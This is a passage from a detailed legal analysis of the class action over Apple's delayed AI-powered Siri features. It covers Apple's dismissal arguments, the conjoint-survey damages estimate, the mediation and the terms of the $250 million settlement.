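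Apple's objection would probably have worked against only some plaintiffs. That might not have mattered much for the California claims, because a class needs only a few suitable representatives. It could have been more serious for a state with a single plaintiff, such as Alaska, which would have had no representative if Rasmussen had dropped out.

### Damages or restitution

Private buyers who win under the Unfair Competition Law or the False Advertising Law can get restitution, the return of money the company should not have taken, but not damages, which compensate for a loss. The two amounts may be similar, but restitution under these laws is an equitable remedy, a kind that courts traditionally grant only when damages would be inadequate.

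AppleInsider's *Lawsuit over Apple Intelligence Siri delays is nitpicking, Apple argues* (2025) reports that Apple relied on *Sonner v. Premier Nutrition*, a 2020 decision by the federal appeals court for the western states. In that case, a buyer of a joint-health drink dropped a claim for damages shortly before trial and asked for restitution of the same amount. The court refused because damages would have been an adequate remedy. Apple argued that the iPhone buyers did not need restitution because they were also claiming damages for fraud, breach of contract and breach of warranty.

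In the complaint, Clarkson Law Firm gives two reasons why restitution might still be necessary. First, the Unfair Competition Law covers more conduct than the other claims, and a violation could be easier to prove, so buyers might win under it and lose on everything else. Second, it was too early to choose between remedies, because the experts had not finished their work and the judge had not decided whether the case could proceed as a class action. The first reason is weaker, because a damages claim can be an adequate remedy even if it is harder to win.

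AppleInsider says Apple directed the argument at the consumer protection claims generally. But the Consumers Legal Remedies Act provides for damages as well as restitution, so Apple could have won this point and still faced a damages claim over the same advertisements.

### Warranty, contract and the other claims

The buyers also brought several older kinds of claim, and Apple argued that each lacked something essential.

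| Claim | Apple's objection | The buyers' answer in the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Express warranty: breaking a stated promise about a product | The buyers described no defect in materials or workmanship and gave Apple no notice of a breach. "Built for Apple Intelligence" was true, because Apple had delivered a suite of such features | Apple's advertising was itself a promise, and notifying Apple would have been futile |
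| Implied warranty: the unwritten guarantee that goods are fit for ordinary use | The phones work for calls, photography, internet access and apps | Goods must also match their advertising |
| Breach of contract | The buyers do not identify a specific promise that Apple broke | Apple's claims about Siri became part of the deal |
| Negligent misrepresentation: carelessly making a false statement | Under the economic-loss rule, buyers who lose only money on a disappointing product must generally rely on contract law | The duty not to mislead people exists apart from any contract |
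| Unjust enrichment: keeping money that it would be unfair to keep | The other claims already cover the same ground | This is a backup in case the other claims fail |

Apple had the stronger argument on implied warranty. An iPhone without Enhanced Siri is still a working phone, and the California warranty statute refers to promises on a product's container or label, which does not easily cover a television commercial.

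The express warranty claim is closer. Apple's point about defects is a good answer to a claim under its standard written warranty, but a specific statement in an advertisement can create a separate one. The difficulty is finding a statement specific enough. "Built for Apple Intelligence" is vague, and Apple did deliver a good deal under that name, while a web page describing what Siri could do with a user's messages is much more definite. The lawyers made their own task harder by stressing that Apple had said "built" rather than "coded", apparently to connect missing software with a warranty on hardware. (Judging by the footnote, they also took the wording of that warranty from Apple's version for Europe, the Middle East and Africa.)

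The lawyers seem to have regarded these claims as secondary. In their request for approval, Clarkson and colleagues said the case rested primarily on state consumer protection laws and listed the three California statutes as examples.

### California law for buyers everywhere

The buyers wanted the court to apply California law to everyone who had bought an eligible phone in the United States. Using a single law would have made the class far easier to manage and avoided differences between state laws. In the Alabama claim, for example, the lawyers asked for the greater of a buyer's actual loss or $100, and for triple damages. Alaska's statute, as they quote it, forbids some deceptive practices "whether or not a person was in fact misled", so reliance might matter less there than in California.

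The plaintiffs gave two main arguments for applying California law. First, Apple's managers planned the advertising and developed the software at the company's headquarters in Cupertino, so California had a strong interest in regulating that work. Second, Apple had itself chosen California law in the license for the iPhone's operating system and in the terms for services such as the App Store, and users must accept both to make much use of an iPhone.

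Apple answered that those terms do not apply to the buyers' claims. This seems right, at least for the software license, because it governs the use of Apple's software and the lawsuit is about how Apple persuaded people to buy phones. The buyers' lawyers argue that the terms take effect "at the point of sale", as soon as customers turn on the phone, but by then customers have already seen the ads and paid.

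Precedent also weighed against the argument about Cupertino. In *Mazza v. American Honda* (2012), the same appeals court that later decided *Sonner* considered a suit by car buyers in 44 states who accused Honda of misleading ads for a braking system. Honda also had its US headquarters in California. The court overturned the approval of a class under California law, holding that each buyer's claim fell under the consumer law of the state where they bought the car. Apple's license terms gave the iPhone buyers an argument the Honda buyers lacked, but it probably would not have been enough.

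Apple raised the issue in its motion mainly to preview what it would argue when the judge considered whether to allow a class action. If Apple had won, the buyers would have had to fall back on the state claims, which involved dozens of sets of rules. Some states were represented by one person, and twelve had no named plaintiff. The settlement avoided the problem because a court can usually approve a settlement class without deciding which state's law applies, as the buyers' lawyers pointed out when they asked for approval.

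### A phone with many selling points

Apple maintained that iPhone buyers had many reasons for their purchases that were unrelated to Enhanced Siri. People replace a phone because the old one is slow or cracked, they want a better camera, or their carrier offers a good trade-in price.

Someone whose four-year-old phone is failing might see the Ramsey commercial, like the idea of an assistant that remembers names, and buy an iPhone 16. California law requires only that the ad be a substantial part of the decision, and it may well have been. But Apple's lawyers could ask whether this person would have bought the same phone anyway, and an honest witness might have to answer "probably". A product with only one purpose, such as a sleeping pill, raises far less doubt about why someone bought it.

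Each plaintiff uses the standard claim that they would not have bought the phone, or "would have paid significantly less for it", had they known the truth. The second half helps people who needed a phone regardless, but it is a little artificial, since buyers rarely negotiate the price of a new iPhone. In practice, paying less would have meant choosing a cheaper model, waiting for a discount, or buying in a market where Apple had to charge less because nobody expected the new Siri.

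Under MacRumors' report on Apple's motion, one reader commented that they had replaced an iPhone 14 with a 16 Pro Max for the AI and "had no other reason to upgrade". An anonymous comment proves little, but a witness like that would have been very useful to the buyers. This reader belongs to the same class as the person with the failing phone, which is a problem for a class action.

Surveys are better suited to showing materiality, which depends on what buyers in general consider important. The complaint relies on the November 2024 survey by the investment bank Morgan Stanley, in which an upgraded Siri ranked first among the Apple Intelligence features. The bank also reported that Apple's AI was, for the first time, among the top five reasons for upgrading a smartphone, and called it "an emerging catalyst".

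The buyers' lawyers stretched these results. They changed the emerging catalyst to "the catalyst of consumers' purchasing decisions" in one passage and called AI features "the primary driver" in another. A place in the top five supports neither description. The finding about Siri compares it only with Apple's other AI features, so Siri could have come first and still mattered less to buyers than battery life. The respondents were prospective buyers around the world, while the lawsuit concerns people in the United States who had already bought.

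A more helpful figure in the complaint is that 50% of iPhone owners who had not upgraded to an iPhone 16 said the delayed rollout of Apple Intelligence had affected their decision. This suggests that news of a delay can change what people do, which is close to what materiality means. But the question was about Apple Intelligence as a whole, and "affected" could mean anything from a passing thought to the deciding factor.

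Apple's conduct may be the strongest evidence that Siri mattered to buyers. Apple could have led its campaign with the camera or the new emoji, but it built a national commercial around one Siri request. Companies don't usually spend that much on a feature they expect customers to ignore. The lawyers also allege that Apple does its own market research and knew how much people wanted a better assistant. If Apple's marketing files contain such research, a jury would probably have found it more persuasive than a survey written for investors.

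### The ruling that never came

Judge Wise was due to hear arguments on the motion on 7 January 2026, but the two sides settled first and the judge never ruled.

A ruling at this stage would have decided only whether the law gave the plaintiffs a remedy, assuming their factual claims were true. If the plaintiffs had won, the case would have continued, but the ruling would not have established that Apple had deceived anyone.

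Apple had already begun handing over documents by the time of the settlement, although AppleInsider had expected that a win for Apple would end the case before the exchange of evidence. Plaintiffs also often get another chance after a dismissal. In *Kapil v. Apple*, a separate class action before the same judge, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss* (2025) allowed the plaintiffs to amend their complaint. A similar order in *Landsheft* might have led to several more months of argument over which plaintiff saw which ad.

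No one can know how many of the 54 claims would have survived. Claims under the Consumers Legal Remedies Act from buyers who remembered the Ramsey commercial probably had the best chance, because they concerned a specific ad and didn't depend on restitution. The implied warranty claim looked much more vulnerable.

The lack of a ruling also matters to other companies that advertise AI products. Clarkson and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier case about a comparable advertising campaign for AI, and that appeals courts had issued virtually no opinions on AI products and services. A ruling in *Landsheft* could have given some guidance on how close to finished an AI feature must be before a company shows it working in a commercial, and whether "some features" in small print is enough of a warning.

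## Putting a dollar figure on the missing features

An iPhone 16 without Enhanced Siri was still a good phone, so buyers could not expect a court to refund the full price. Their lawyers had to work out how much of that price was for the missing features. This was difficult because Apple never charged separately for Enhanced Siri or sold the same phone both with and without it.

### The price premium and the rule in *Comcast*

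The lawyers based their figure on a price premium, the extra amount buyers paid because of a challenged advertising claim. *Apple settles lawsuit over late Siri AI features for $250M* (Nellis, 2026) described this as the plaintiffs' theory of harm. Suppose a phone sells for $1,000 but would have sold for $950 if everyone had known a feature was missing. Every buyer has overpaid by $50, including those who never saw the ads, because the extra demand from the ads raised the price.

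The theory is useful in a class action because a buyer who urgently needed a new phone and one who upgraded only for the AI have suffered the same kind of loss. Judge Larry Burns of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California illustrated this in *Waller v. Hewlett-Packard Company et al* (2013) with a car whose headlights don't work. The car is worth less even to an owner who drives only in daylight, because everyone who buys a car pays something for working headlights.

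A damages figure must also match the wrong the plaintiffs are trying to prove. The U.S. Supreme Court set out this rule in *Comcast Corp. et al. v. Behrend et al* (2013). Cable television subscribers around Philadelphia accused Comcast of keeping prices high by buying up and swapping local cable systems, and they offered four theories of how this had raised their bills. The trial judge allowed a class action on only one, that Comcast had discouraged other companies from building competing networks. But the subscribers' expert had calculated $875.6 million for all four theories together, without separating out the amount for that one. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the class action should not have been allowed. Damages calculations "need not be exact", but they must measure only the harm from the theory still in the case.

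Measuring what buyers paid for Apple Intelligence as a whole would have been the equivalent mistake in *Landsheft*. Apple had delivered much of it, so the total would have included money for tools buyers were already using.

### How a conjoint survey works

People give unreliable answers when asked directly what a better voice assistant is worth. Few have thought about it, and anyone can name a high figure without having to pay it. In choice-based conjoint analysis, a market research method, people choose between whole products instead.

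The researcher picks a handful of features, gives each two or more versions, and adds a range of prices. Software combines these into imaginary phones. Each respondent chooses one phone from a set of several, perhaps a dozen times, with different combinations each time. Because many things vary at once, respondents may not notice which feature the study is about.

Here is an invented example of one screen.

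| | Phone A | Phone B | Phone C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Standard | Better | Standard |
| Assistant | Advanced | Basic | Basic |
| Price | $900 | $950 | $800 |

After collecting thousands of such choices, the researcher looks for the weights that best explain them. Suppose the better camera adds 0.6 to a phone's score, the advanced assistant adds 0.3, and every extra $100 subtracts 0.5. Relative to a basic $800 phone, Phone C scores 0, Phone A scores 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and Phone B scores 0.6 − 0.75 = −0.15.

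A standard model turns the scores into probabilities. The chance that someone picks Phone A is e^(−0.2) divided by the sum of e^(−0.2), e^(−0.15) and e^0, or about 31%. The same calculation gives about 32% for Phone B and 37% for Phone C.

The weights also give each feature a dollar value. If $100 takes away 0.5, each dollar takes away 0.005, so the assistant's 0.3 is worth $60 and the camera's 0.6 is worth $120. Two phones that differ only in their assistant would sell equally well if the one with the advanced assistant cost $60 more. Real studies usually estimate separate weights for each respondent and then simulate a market, but they convert choices into dollar values in much the same way.

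### From 5.5% to $2.26 billion

The buyers' lawyers hired Steven Gaskin, a survey expert, to run a study of this kind. According to Clarkson and colleagues, Gaskin found that replacing "Includes Basic Siri" with "Includes an AI Enhanced Siri" added 5.5% to an iPhone's price. Their summary for the court omits the number of respondents and the other features on the screen.

Colin Weir, an economist, then applied that percentage to Apple's sales data. The average price was about $1,110, and 5.5% of that came to $61.06 per device. For 37,078,131 devices, the total was $2,264,064,781, about nine times what Apple later agreed to pay. Weir called this the maximum the buyers could win at trial on this theory.

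Weir's total comes from a simple multiplication, so nearly all the uncertainty is in the 5.5%. The total implies sales of about $41 billion, so each percentage point adds about $412 million. If Gaskin's survey had produced 3% instead, the total would have been roughly $1.2 billion.

A percentage also gives different buyers different losses for the same software. The loss comes to $33 on a $599 iPhone 16e and $77 on the iPhone 16 Pro Max that Shaun Carroll of Alabama ordered for about $1,400. In the July 2026 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, however, Judge Wise wrote that the underlying value of the Enhanced Siri features was the same on every eligible device. A uniform value seems more natural for an assistant that was supposed to do the same things on each phone. Choosing a percentage or a flat amount has little effect on the total, as long as the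 average is right, but it matters to a buyer who paid much more or less than $1,110.

The survey's wording raises a more serious question, because someone who chooses a phone that "includes" a feature will probably expect it to work on the first day. That assumption fits Nyrek Mason, who bought an iPhone 16 in September 2024, when the Bella Ramsey commercial showed the Siri features already working. It fits Devon Simmons less well, who bought a phone in July 2024, when Apple was still promising the features for later. A promise is normally worth less than a finished feature, so 5.5% may be too high for early buyers.

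"Basic Siri" may also understate what buyers received. By mid-December 2024, their phones had the redesigned Siri, which could pass questions to ChatGPT. But "AI Enhanced Siri" is a bland label, and respondents who had watched the airport demonstration might have paid more for the features it showed.

The timing of the consumer surveys could have raised or lowered the figure. The lawyers worked on the surveys with their experts for the October 2025 mediation, about a year after the iPhone 16 went on sale. By then the delay was well known, and people's interest in AI assistants may have grown or faded.

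### What buyers would pay and what Apple would have charged

A more basic objection from economists is that many conjoint surveys measure what customers would pay, not what a company would charge. The two can differ widely, as another invented example shows.

Suppose a phone costs $600 to make and sells for $1,000 to 100 customers. Without its new assistant, 80 of them would still pay $1,000, but the other 20 would buy it only at $900. The company would make a profit of $32,000 by selling 80 phones at $1,000, but only $30,000 by selling all 100 at $900. It would therefore keep the price at $1,000, so on this view the 80 customers haven't overpaid, because they would have paid the same without the assistant.

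Experts for buyers usually hold sales fixed and estimate the price that would have sold the same 100 phones without the assistant. That price is $900, so the premium is $100 per phone. The experts can defend this approach by pointing out that the company did sell 100 phones, with the help of a false claim. But the estimated premium for the same market is either nothing or $100, depending on what the expert assumes about the seller.

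Apple's actual prices partly support the skeptics. The basic iPhone 16 started at $799, the same as the iPhone 15 a year earlier. Apple did not raise the price of the iPhone 15 Pro when it announced Enhanced Siri, or cut the price of the iPhone 16 when it announced the delay. Taking 5.5% off $799 gives about $755, an unusual price for Apple, which tends to end its prices in 99.

Still, steady list prices don't prove that the premium was zero. Without the promise of a new Siri, Apple might have sold fewer phones, or carriers might have offered larger trade-in discounts, and neither would change the list price. Comparing carrier deals and second-hand prices before and after 7 March 2025, when buyers learned the features would be late, would help check the survey.

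There is also evidence that conjoint surveys tend to produce high dollar values. In *Does Conjoint Analysis Reliably Value Patents?*, Chao and Donovan (2021) ran two surveys to test the method. Most of the dollar values they got were irrationally high, and they found that a researcher could manipulate the results. They had more confidence in the method for comparing features than for pricing them. A survey could therefore correctly find that buyers prefer a better Siri to a basic one, even if the $61 figure is far from accurate.

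The $61 figure is plausible at first glance. Spread over three years of use, it comes to about $1.70 a month, which is not much for an assistant that works as advertised. But it is unclear whether Apple would have charged $61 less without the promised features.

### How courts have treated these surveys

Courts in California have disagreed about how much the seller's side matters. In *Zakaria v. Gerber*, a case about infant formula, a federal judge decertified a class because the survey showed only what parents were willing to pay. The appeals court agreed in 2018 that this did not show they had paid a higher price. The same year, in *Hadley v. Kellogg*, a case about sugary cereals, Judge Lucy Koh accepted a conjoint study that Gaskin had designed and Weir would use to calculate damages. Koh accepted it because the experts used real market prices and the quantities Kellogg had sold.

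Gaskin and Weir therefore had a favorable precedent in the district where *Landsheft* was pending. Apple would also have had trouble calling the method worthless, because it had used a conjoint survey itself in its 2012 patent trial against Samsung.

Judges have increasingly let juries weigh the weaknesses in these studies. In *MacDougall v. American Honda* (2021), the appeals court for the western states revived a conjoint survey that a trial judge had thrown out, holding that most such criticisms affect how much weight the survey deserves. In *Lytle v. Nutramax* (2024), a case about a dog supplement, the same court let a class action go forward before the expert had run the survey. The trial judge in *Maldonado et al v. Apple, Inc et al* (2021), a dispute over replacement iPhones and iPads, found nearly all the expert evidence from both sides fit for trial.

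A judge would probably have allowed the 5.5% figure as evidence if Apple had tried to exclude it, though a jury might have accepted a much smaller number. Apple saw the buyers' damages case during mediation, where the two sides exchanged rebuttal reports, but no Apple expert has responded to Gaskin in public and no lawyer has cross-examined him before a judge.

An older case with facts closer to *Landsheft* is less encouraging for the iPhone buyers. Before Windows Vista came out, PC makers sold computers labeled "Windows Vista Capable", some of which could run only its most basic version. Buyers sued Microsoft, arguing that the campaign had increased demand and so raised the price of those machines. In *Kelley v. Microsoft Corporation* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2009), Judge Marsha Pechman at first allowed a class on that theory. She reversed that decision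 in the *Order Decertifying Class* because the buyers had not shown that the campaign raised prices across the class, and she later refused a narrower class too. The iPhone buyers at least had a survey that tried to isolate the effect of the claim, but they would also have had to prove that actual prices had risen.

### Does a free update cancel the loss?

Apple also disputed the assumption that the features would never arrive, arguing that buyers' damages would disappear entirely once it delivered the features. Even if a court rejected that argument, the premium might be smaller than Gaskin's estimate, which assumed that the feature never arrived rather than that it arrived late. Apple was about a month from presenting the new Siri when the two sides signed the settlement in May 2026.

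Clarkson and colleagues told the court that this argument could have left the buyers with nothing, and cited *Waller* as their example. (Lawyers asking a judge to approve a settlement often stress the cases against them, since a risky lawsuit makes the deal look better.)

Hewlett-Packard sold its SimpleSave drives as an automatic way to back up a computer, but they skipped some less common file types unless the owner changed the settings. Robert Waller bought one in March 2010. That August, HP released a free update that fixed the problem, and Waller's drive installed it on the 21st. Burns agreed with Waller on almost every other point, including that buyers lost money when they bought the drives and that there was a credible way to calculate the loss, which Waller put at $12 to $30 a drive.

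Burns nevertheless refused to allow a class, and gave the update as the only reason. With the update, Burns wrote, buyers "now have just what they paid for". A long class action would mean large legal costs to recover something HP had already provided.

The decision would have helped Apple, since every eligible phone can run Siri AI at no charge. But *Waller* probably would not have ended the case. It came from a trial judge in another district, so Judge Wise did not have to follow it. Waller waited about five months for a fix, whereas someone who bought an iPhone 16 at launch waited two years. Waller also conceded under oath that a drive with the update would meet his expectations, and his lawyers barely answered HP's argument, as Burns pointed out more than once. Finally, Burns treated the case as one about restitution, while the iPhone buyers also sought damages, which can compensate people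 for the time they went without something.

Their main reply is that they lost money at the time of purchase, when they paid the "premium price" alleged in the complaint in *Varbanovski v. Apple Inc*. The appeals court accepted a similar theory in *Nguyen v. Nissan* (2019), where car buyers claimed they had overpaid for a defective clutch whether or not it ever failed. That decision came six years after *Waller*, and Judge Wise would have had to follow it.

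Delivering Siri AI for free also helps Apple's case less than it seems to. Apple had always said that Apple Intelligence would cost nothing extra, so not charging for Siri AI was part of the original bargain. A hotel guest who pays more for a room with a pool has not received what they paid for if the pool is closed until the last afternoon.

Apple's claim that delivering the features eliminates the whole loss is therefore hard to accept after a two-year wait. But the full 5.5% is also hard to justify for someone who kept the phone and now uses Siri AI every day.

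### Pricing a delay

A model of delay would have to put a value on time, and the buyers' experts could have approached that in two ways.

They could still have measured value at the time of purchase, but with a survey that described the enhanced Siri as available immediately, expected within a year, expected in two years, or not coming at all, rather than offering only a basic or an enhanced Siri. The premium would be the difference in value between what Apple's advertising led people to expect and what an honest advertisement would have told them.

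That depends on what Apple could honestly have said at the time. If Craig Federighi was right that Apple expected to release the features by spring 2025, an honest advertisement in September 2024 would have promised them within several months. The difference between "now" and "by spring" is probably worth much less than $61. If Apple's managers knew that the software was nowhere near ready, an honest advertisement would have been closer to "we don't know when", and the premium would be larger. The dispute over what Apple knew could therefore affect the premium a good deal, though it matters little to whether the ads broke California's consumer laws. Under *Comcast*, the experts would have to use the comparison that matched what the buyers proved.

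The other approach measures the use that people lost. As a rough illustration, Gaskin's $61 premium, if correct, can be spread evenly over three years. Someone who bought an iPhone 16 on 20 September 2024, expected the new Siri at once and keeps the phone until September 2027 will have gone without it for 24 of 36 months, a loss of about $41. A buyer who read the small print and allowed Apple a full year has lost only the 12 months after that, or about $20. The total would be around $1.5 billion if every class member were in the first position, or $750 million if they were all in the second.

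An even spread is too simple, though. Owners who traded in their phones before September 2026 never had Siri AI on them, so their loss could be close to the full premium, unless the next owner paid extra for a promised update. People who happily used ChatGPT in the meantime lost less than those with no good substitute. The final year of a phone's life may also be worth less than the first, when the battery is fresh and the owner is most interested in new features. Apple's planned daily limits on Siri AI would reduce the value of late delivery slightly further for heavy users.

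An expert could estimate averages for most of this from surveys and trade-in records, but each added difference would give Apple another argument that individual questions outweighed the shared ones. When the two sides reached their deal in principle in December 2025, the experts also didn't know how long the delay would last, because Apple had said only that the features would come in 2026.

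## Negotiating the settlement and what each side gave up

In the fall of 2025, with Apple still denying all the buyers' claims, the two sides took the dispute to Layn Phillips, a retired federal judge who works as a mediator. Phillips couldn't impose a result, but he could question each side's arguments and push them towards a figure that both would accept.

### Three days of mediation

The main public account of the talks is the *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement*, by Clarkson and colleagues. They wrote it to persuade a judge that they had bargained hard, so they dwell on the difficulties.

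The first session, on 24 October 2025, took a full day. Both sides had exchanged written arguments beforehand and presented their main evidence much as they would in court. Two other mediators assisted Phillips. One of them, Clay Cogman, had worked on a $1.5 billion class settlement with the AI company Anthropic. The two sides did not reach a deal that day, but they agreed to try again while continuing to litigate.

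The two sides met for the second time on 8 December. They were still deadlocked on some issues late in the day, but reached an agreement in principle that evening or shortly before. They spent the next nine days finishing a term sheet, a short document listing the main points, and told the court about the deal on 18 December.

The full agreement took almost five more months. On 13 March 2026 the two sides asked for extra time because they could not resolve all their disputes, and on 23 March they went back to Phillips for a third full day. They sent him more legal arguments in April and signed the agreement on 5 May. The lawyers don't identify the issues that held them up, so it is unclear whether the $250 million was ever in doubt after December.

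In a July 2026 order, Judge Wise of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the negotiations had been serious, informed and free of collusion. Mediation is confidential, so Wise must have relied largely on the lawyers' description of the talks and on the terms they had reached.

### What the buyers' lawyers saw before signing

Apple gave the buyers' lawyers 14,471 documents totaling 38,315 pages, plus videos and spreadsheets, almost 100 gigabytes in all. Apple also answered two sets of written questions under oath, including some about how and when it had developed the features. After the March mediation, the lawyers interviewed an Apple employee. They had also hired an investigative firm to help find whistleblowers, but they don't mention whether it found any.

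The plaintiffs' lawyers sent Apple 68 document requests on 1 October 2025, and Apple objected to many of them as too broad or irrelevant. Apple supplied some material for the October mediation but made its first formal delivery of documents on 3 December, five days before the agreement in principle. The lawyers therefore settled the outline of the deal after a fairly brief look at Apple's files and did much of their checking afterwards.

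The term sheet provided for this later checking, which lawyers call confirmatory discovery. It is common when a case settles early, and it gave the buyers' side several months to look for evidence that the settlement was too low. But finding such evidence would have meant reopening an agreement they had already announced to the court.

The lawyers refer at one point to "sworn testimony" from Apple personnel, but their detailed account mentions only the written answers and the interview, not a deposition, in which a witness answers the other side's questions under oath. There is therefore no sign that Craig Federighi or the managers of the Siri team had to explain under oath what they knew in June 2024.

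Very little of this material is public. In the background section of the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release*, the two sides state that discovery confirmed "the existence, development, and marketing of the Apple Intelligence features at issue". "Existence" is a surprising word for the buyers' lawyers to accept, since they had accused Apple of advertising something that did not exist. It would fit Federighi's account of a working first version, but the sentence gives no date and could equally refer to software that Apple had by early 2026.

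### Why each side settled

The buyers' lawyers listed six risks of continuing the case. Three were Apple's main defenses: it had disclosed a gradual rollout, it had delivered more than 20 other features, and people buy iPhones for many reasons. Two more came from the lack of earlier cases about AI advertising, which made it unclear how buyers would prove reliance or separate out their losses. The sixth was that AI was changing so quickly that consumers' expectations might shift before a trial.

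Apple expected to release the new Siri in 2026, and a trial could easily have come later, when Apple's argument about delivering it for free would have been stronger. The plaintiffs' lawyers could also have lost at several points before reaching a jury, because the court had not ruled on the motion to dismiss or approved a class action outside a settlement.

These are good reasons to settle a case like this, but they don't explain why the figure was $250 million. The lawyers have not published the offers that led to it.

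Apple has said little about why it settled. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Some iPhone owners could get up to $95 payment* quotes Apple's statement that it settled "to stay focused on doing what we do best". Apple said the dispute was about "the availability of two additional features", which makes it sound like a scheduling problem, but the buyers' complaint was that Apple had misled them. In the agreement, Apple also said it wanted to avoid more legal costs, though these alone would hardly justify such a large payment.

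Apple could have had good reason to settle even if it thought it would probably win. If its lawyers had given the buyers a one-in-eight chance of winning the full $2.26 billion, the expected loss would have been about $283 million, more than the $250 million settlement. The real calculation would have been more complicated, because a jury could have awarded a smaller sum or added punitive damages. The settlement was also only about 0.6% of the roughly $41 billion in sales implied by the buyers' damages estimate, so Apple could easily afford to remove the risk.

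Apple also had reasons to avoid a long public fight. Continuing would probably have meant executive depositions and the disclosure of more internal messages. A finding that the advertisements were misleading might have helped the shareholders who were suing over the same delay. Apple signed about five weeks before it presented Siri AI in June 2026, when an open lawsuit over its last Siri announcement would have been awkward. Apple has not confirmed that any of this influenced its decision.

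### How the class grew

The original case covered only iPhone 16 buyers, but the settlement added buyers of the two iPhone 15 Pro models and set an earlier starting date. The buyers' lawyers said the two sides made these changes early in the settlement process. The lawyers called them "minor" and explained that Apple had also marketed Enhanced Siri for the two older phones.

Someone who bought an iPhone 15 Pro in July 2024 would have received nothing under the old definition but could still have sued Apple. This buyer can now claim a payment, but loses the right to sue unless they opt out.

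Apple gained a good deal from settling with the wider class. If it had paid $250 million to iPhone 16 buyers alone, iPhone 15 Pro owners could still have brought almost the same case.

The benefit to iPhone 16 buyers is less clear. The lawyers wrote that the change "yielded additional value to the Settlement Class", but they don't state how many phones it added or whether Apple raised its offer in return. Paying the added buyers leaves less for everyone else, unless there is enough money to pay every claimant the maximum or Apple paid more for the wider class.

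The lawyers also argued that the settlement releases no additional claims, because their amended complaint contains no new kind of claim. The amended complaint adds no new legal theories, but the settlement does release additional claims, because it covers a group of buyers whom the earlier complaint had left out.

Many of those buyers have weaker cases because they bought their phones in the summer of 2024, before the Bella Ramsey commercial. They will still receive the same amount per phone as someone who bought an iPhone 16 because of the ad. Five named plaintiffs who did not sign the agreement asked Judge Wise on 19 May 2026 to consider dividing the class, arguing that its members' claims differed greatly in value. Wise refused, partly because these plaintiffs had not proposed a division in their own complaint.

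### When Apple has to pay

Apple pays the $250 million in stages. The first payment of $5,444,056, about 2% of the total, was to cover notices and administration. It was due within 30 days of preliminary approval, or by 16 August 2026.

Apple must next pay the lawyers' fees and expenses, within 30 days of the judge's order approving them, even if someone appeals. The lawyers must promise to repay money if a court later reduces the award.

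Apple owes the rest within 30 days after the effective date. If an appeal is still pending a year after final approval, Apple must pay at that point instead. The final hearing is now due on 24 February 2027, according to *What is the Apple Siri settlement?* (Lake, 2026). If Judge Wise approved the deal that day and nobody appealed, Apple would probably have to pay the balance by late April. A long appeal could delay payment until February 2028.

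The payment schedule benefits Apple financially. At 4% interest, holding the remaining $244.6 million for a year would earn the company almost $10 million. Once the money is in the settlement fund, any interest belongs to the class, and Apple cannot take back any unclaimed money.

### No admission and no new advertising rules

Apple still denies wrongdoing and says in the agreement that it acted in good faith and that the claims have no merit. The buyers' lawyers have not conceded that their case was weak. Neither side may use the settlement in another case as proof that Apple was liable.

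Both sides can discuss the case in public, but they have agreed to keep their comments neutral and accurate, and not to suggest that Apple admitted liability or that the accusations were proven. Brian Danitz, one of the lead lawyers, followed these terms in Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy's *$250 Million Settlement Proposed in Apple AI False Advertising Case*, where he referred to Apple's "alleged failure" to deliver the features. The terms don't bind journalists, and the headline of Mealey's *Judge Grants Preliminary OK To $250M Settlement For Apple's Misleading AI Claims* (2026) omits "alleged".

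Despite these limits, the agreement requires the administrator to post the amended complaint on the settlement website, where any buyer can read the lawyers' much harsher description of Apple's conduct.

The agreement sets no rules for Apple's future advertising. Apple did not promise to label unfinished features more clearly or to wait until software works before showing it in a commercial. It also did not agree to a deadline for delivering the AI-powered Siri.

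Banning the old advertisements would have achieved little, because Apple had withdrawn the commercial more than a year earlier. A rule about unfinished features could have helped future buyers, but it would not have compensated people who had already bought phones. The National Advertising Division got more from Apple on this point than the lawsuit did. Apple agreed to follow its recommendations about availability claims, though that commitment is voluntary, unlike a court order.

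### What buyers can no longer sue over

Buyers who stay in the class give up claims that relate to "the same facts underlying the claims asserted in the Lawsuit". Someone who takes $25 can't later sue Apple over the same Siri advertisements, whether for fraud, breach of contract or on any other legal ground. The release also protects Apple's executives, employees, contractors and insurers.

The release also covers unknown claims, so the class gives up the protection of Section 1542 of the California Civil Code. That section normally lets people who sign a general release keep claims they didn't know about, if knowing would have materially affected their decision to settle.

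Suppose the shareholder cases uncover an email from June 2024 in which a senior Apple manager wrote that the features could not possibly be ready within a year. The email would be strong evidence for a fraud claim, but class members would have given up the right to use it to sue Apple again. Such waivers are routine in California settlements. This one puts buyers in a somewhat harder position than usual, because they must decide whether to stay in the class while most of Apple's internal records are still private.

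The table applies the release to some possible disputes, assuming the buyer stays in the class and the settlement takes effect.

| Complaint | Could the buyer still sue? |
|---|---|
| New evidence suggests Apple knew in 2024 that Siri would be late | No |
| An eligible iPhone overheats and injures its owner or damages a desk | Yes. The release excludes injury, property damage and product liability |
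| An iPhone owner also lost money on Apple shares because of the delay | Yes, through the two shareholder cases that the release excludes |
| The administrator refuses to pay a valid claim | The buyer could ask Judge Wise's court to enforce the agreement |
| A Mac bought for the same Siri features did not have them | Probably, because the settlement concerns only the eligible iPhones |

The scope of the release is not perfectly clear. The buyers' lawyers describe it as "narrowly tailored" to claims about Enhanced Siri, but that name does not appear in the clause. The release also covers claims that "could have been asserted" in the complaint, which, read alone, might include almost any grievance about these phones. A court would probably read it more narrowly. In *Hesse v. Sprint* (2010), the appeals court for the western states held that a class settlement over one set of phone charges did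 not stop customers from suing over a different charge.

Apple's planned daily limits on Siri AI could test this. If the limits begin before the effective date, Apple might argue that any lawsuit over them relates to the same promises about Siri. Buyers could reply that the limits are new conduct and that nobody complained about them in *Landsheft*. That argument seems stronger for a claim about the limits than for one based on Apple's 2024 statement that Apple Intelligence was free.

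Apple gives a narrower release in return. It can't sue the named plaintiffs or their lawyers for bringing the case, but it can still pursue anyone who files a fraudulent claim.

### Apple's right to cancel

Apple is paying largely to avoid further lawsuits, so the deal is worth much less to the company if many buyers opt out. The agreement therefore lets Apple cancel if opt-outs exceed a certain threshold. Cancelling would void the settlement for everyone, including people who had already filed claims, and the lawsuit would resume.

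The two sides gave the threshold to the court confidentially. Keeping it secret makes it harder for an outside law firm to recruit just enough people to endanger the deal and then demand payment to back down. The ban on mass opt-outs also makes this harder.

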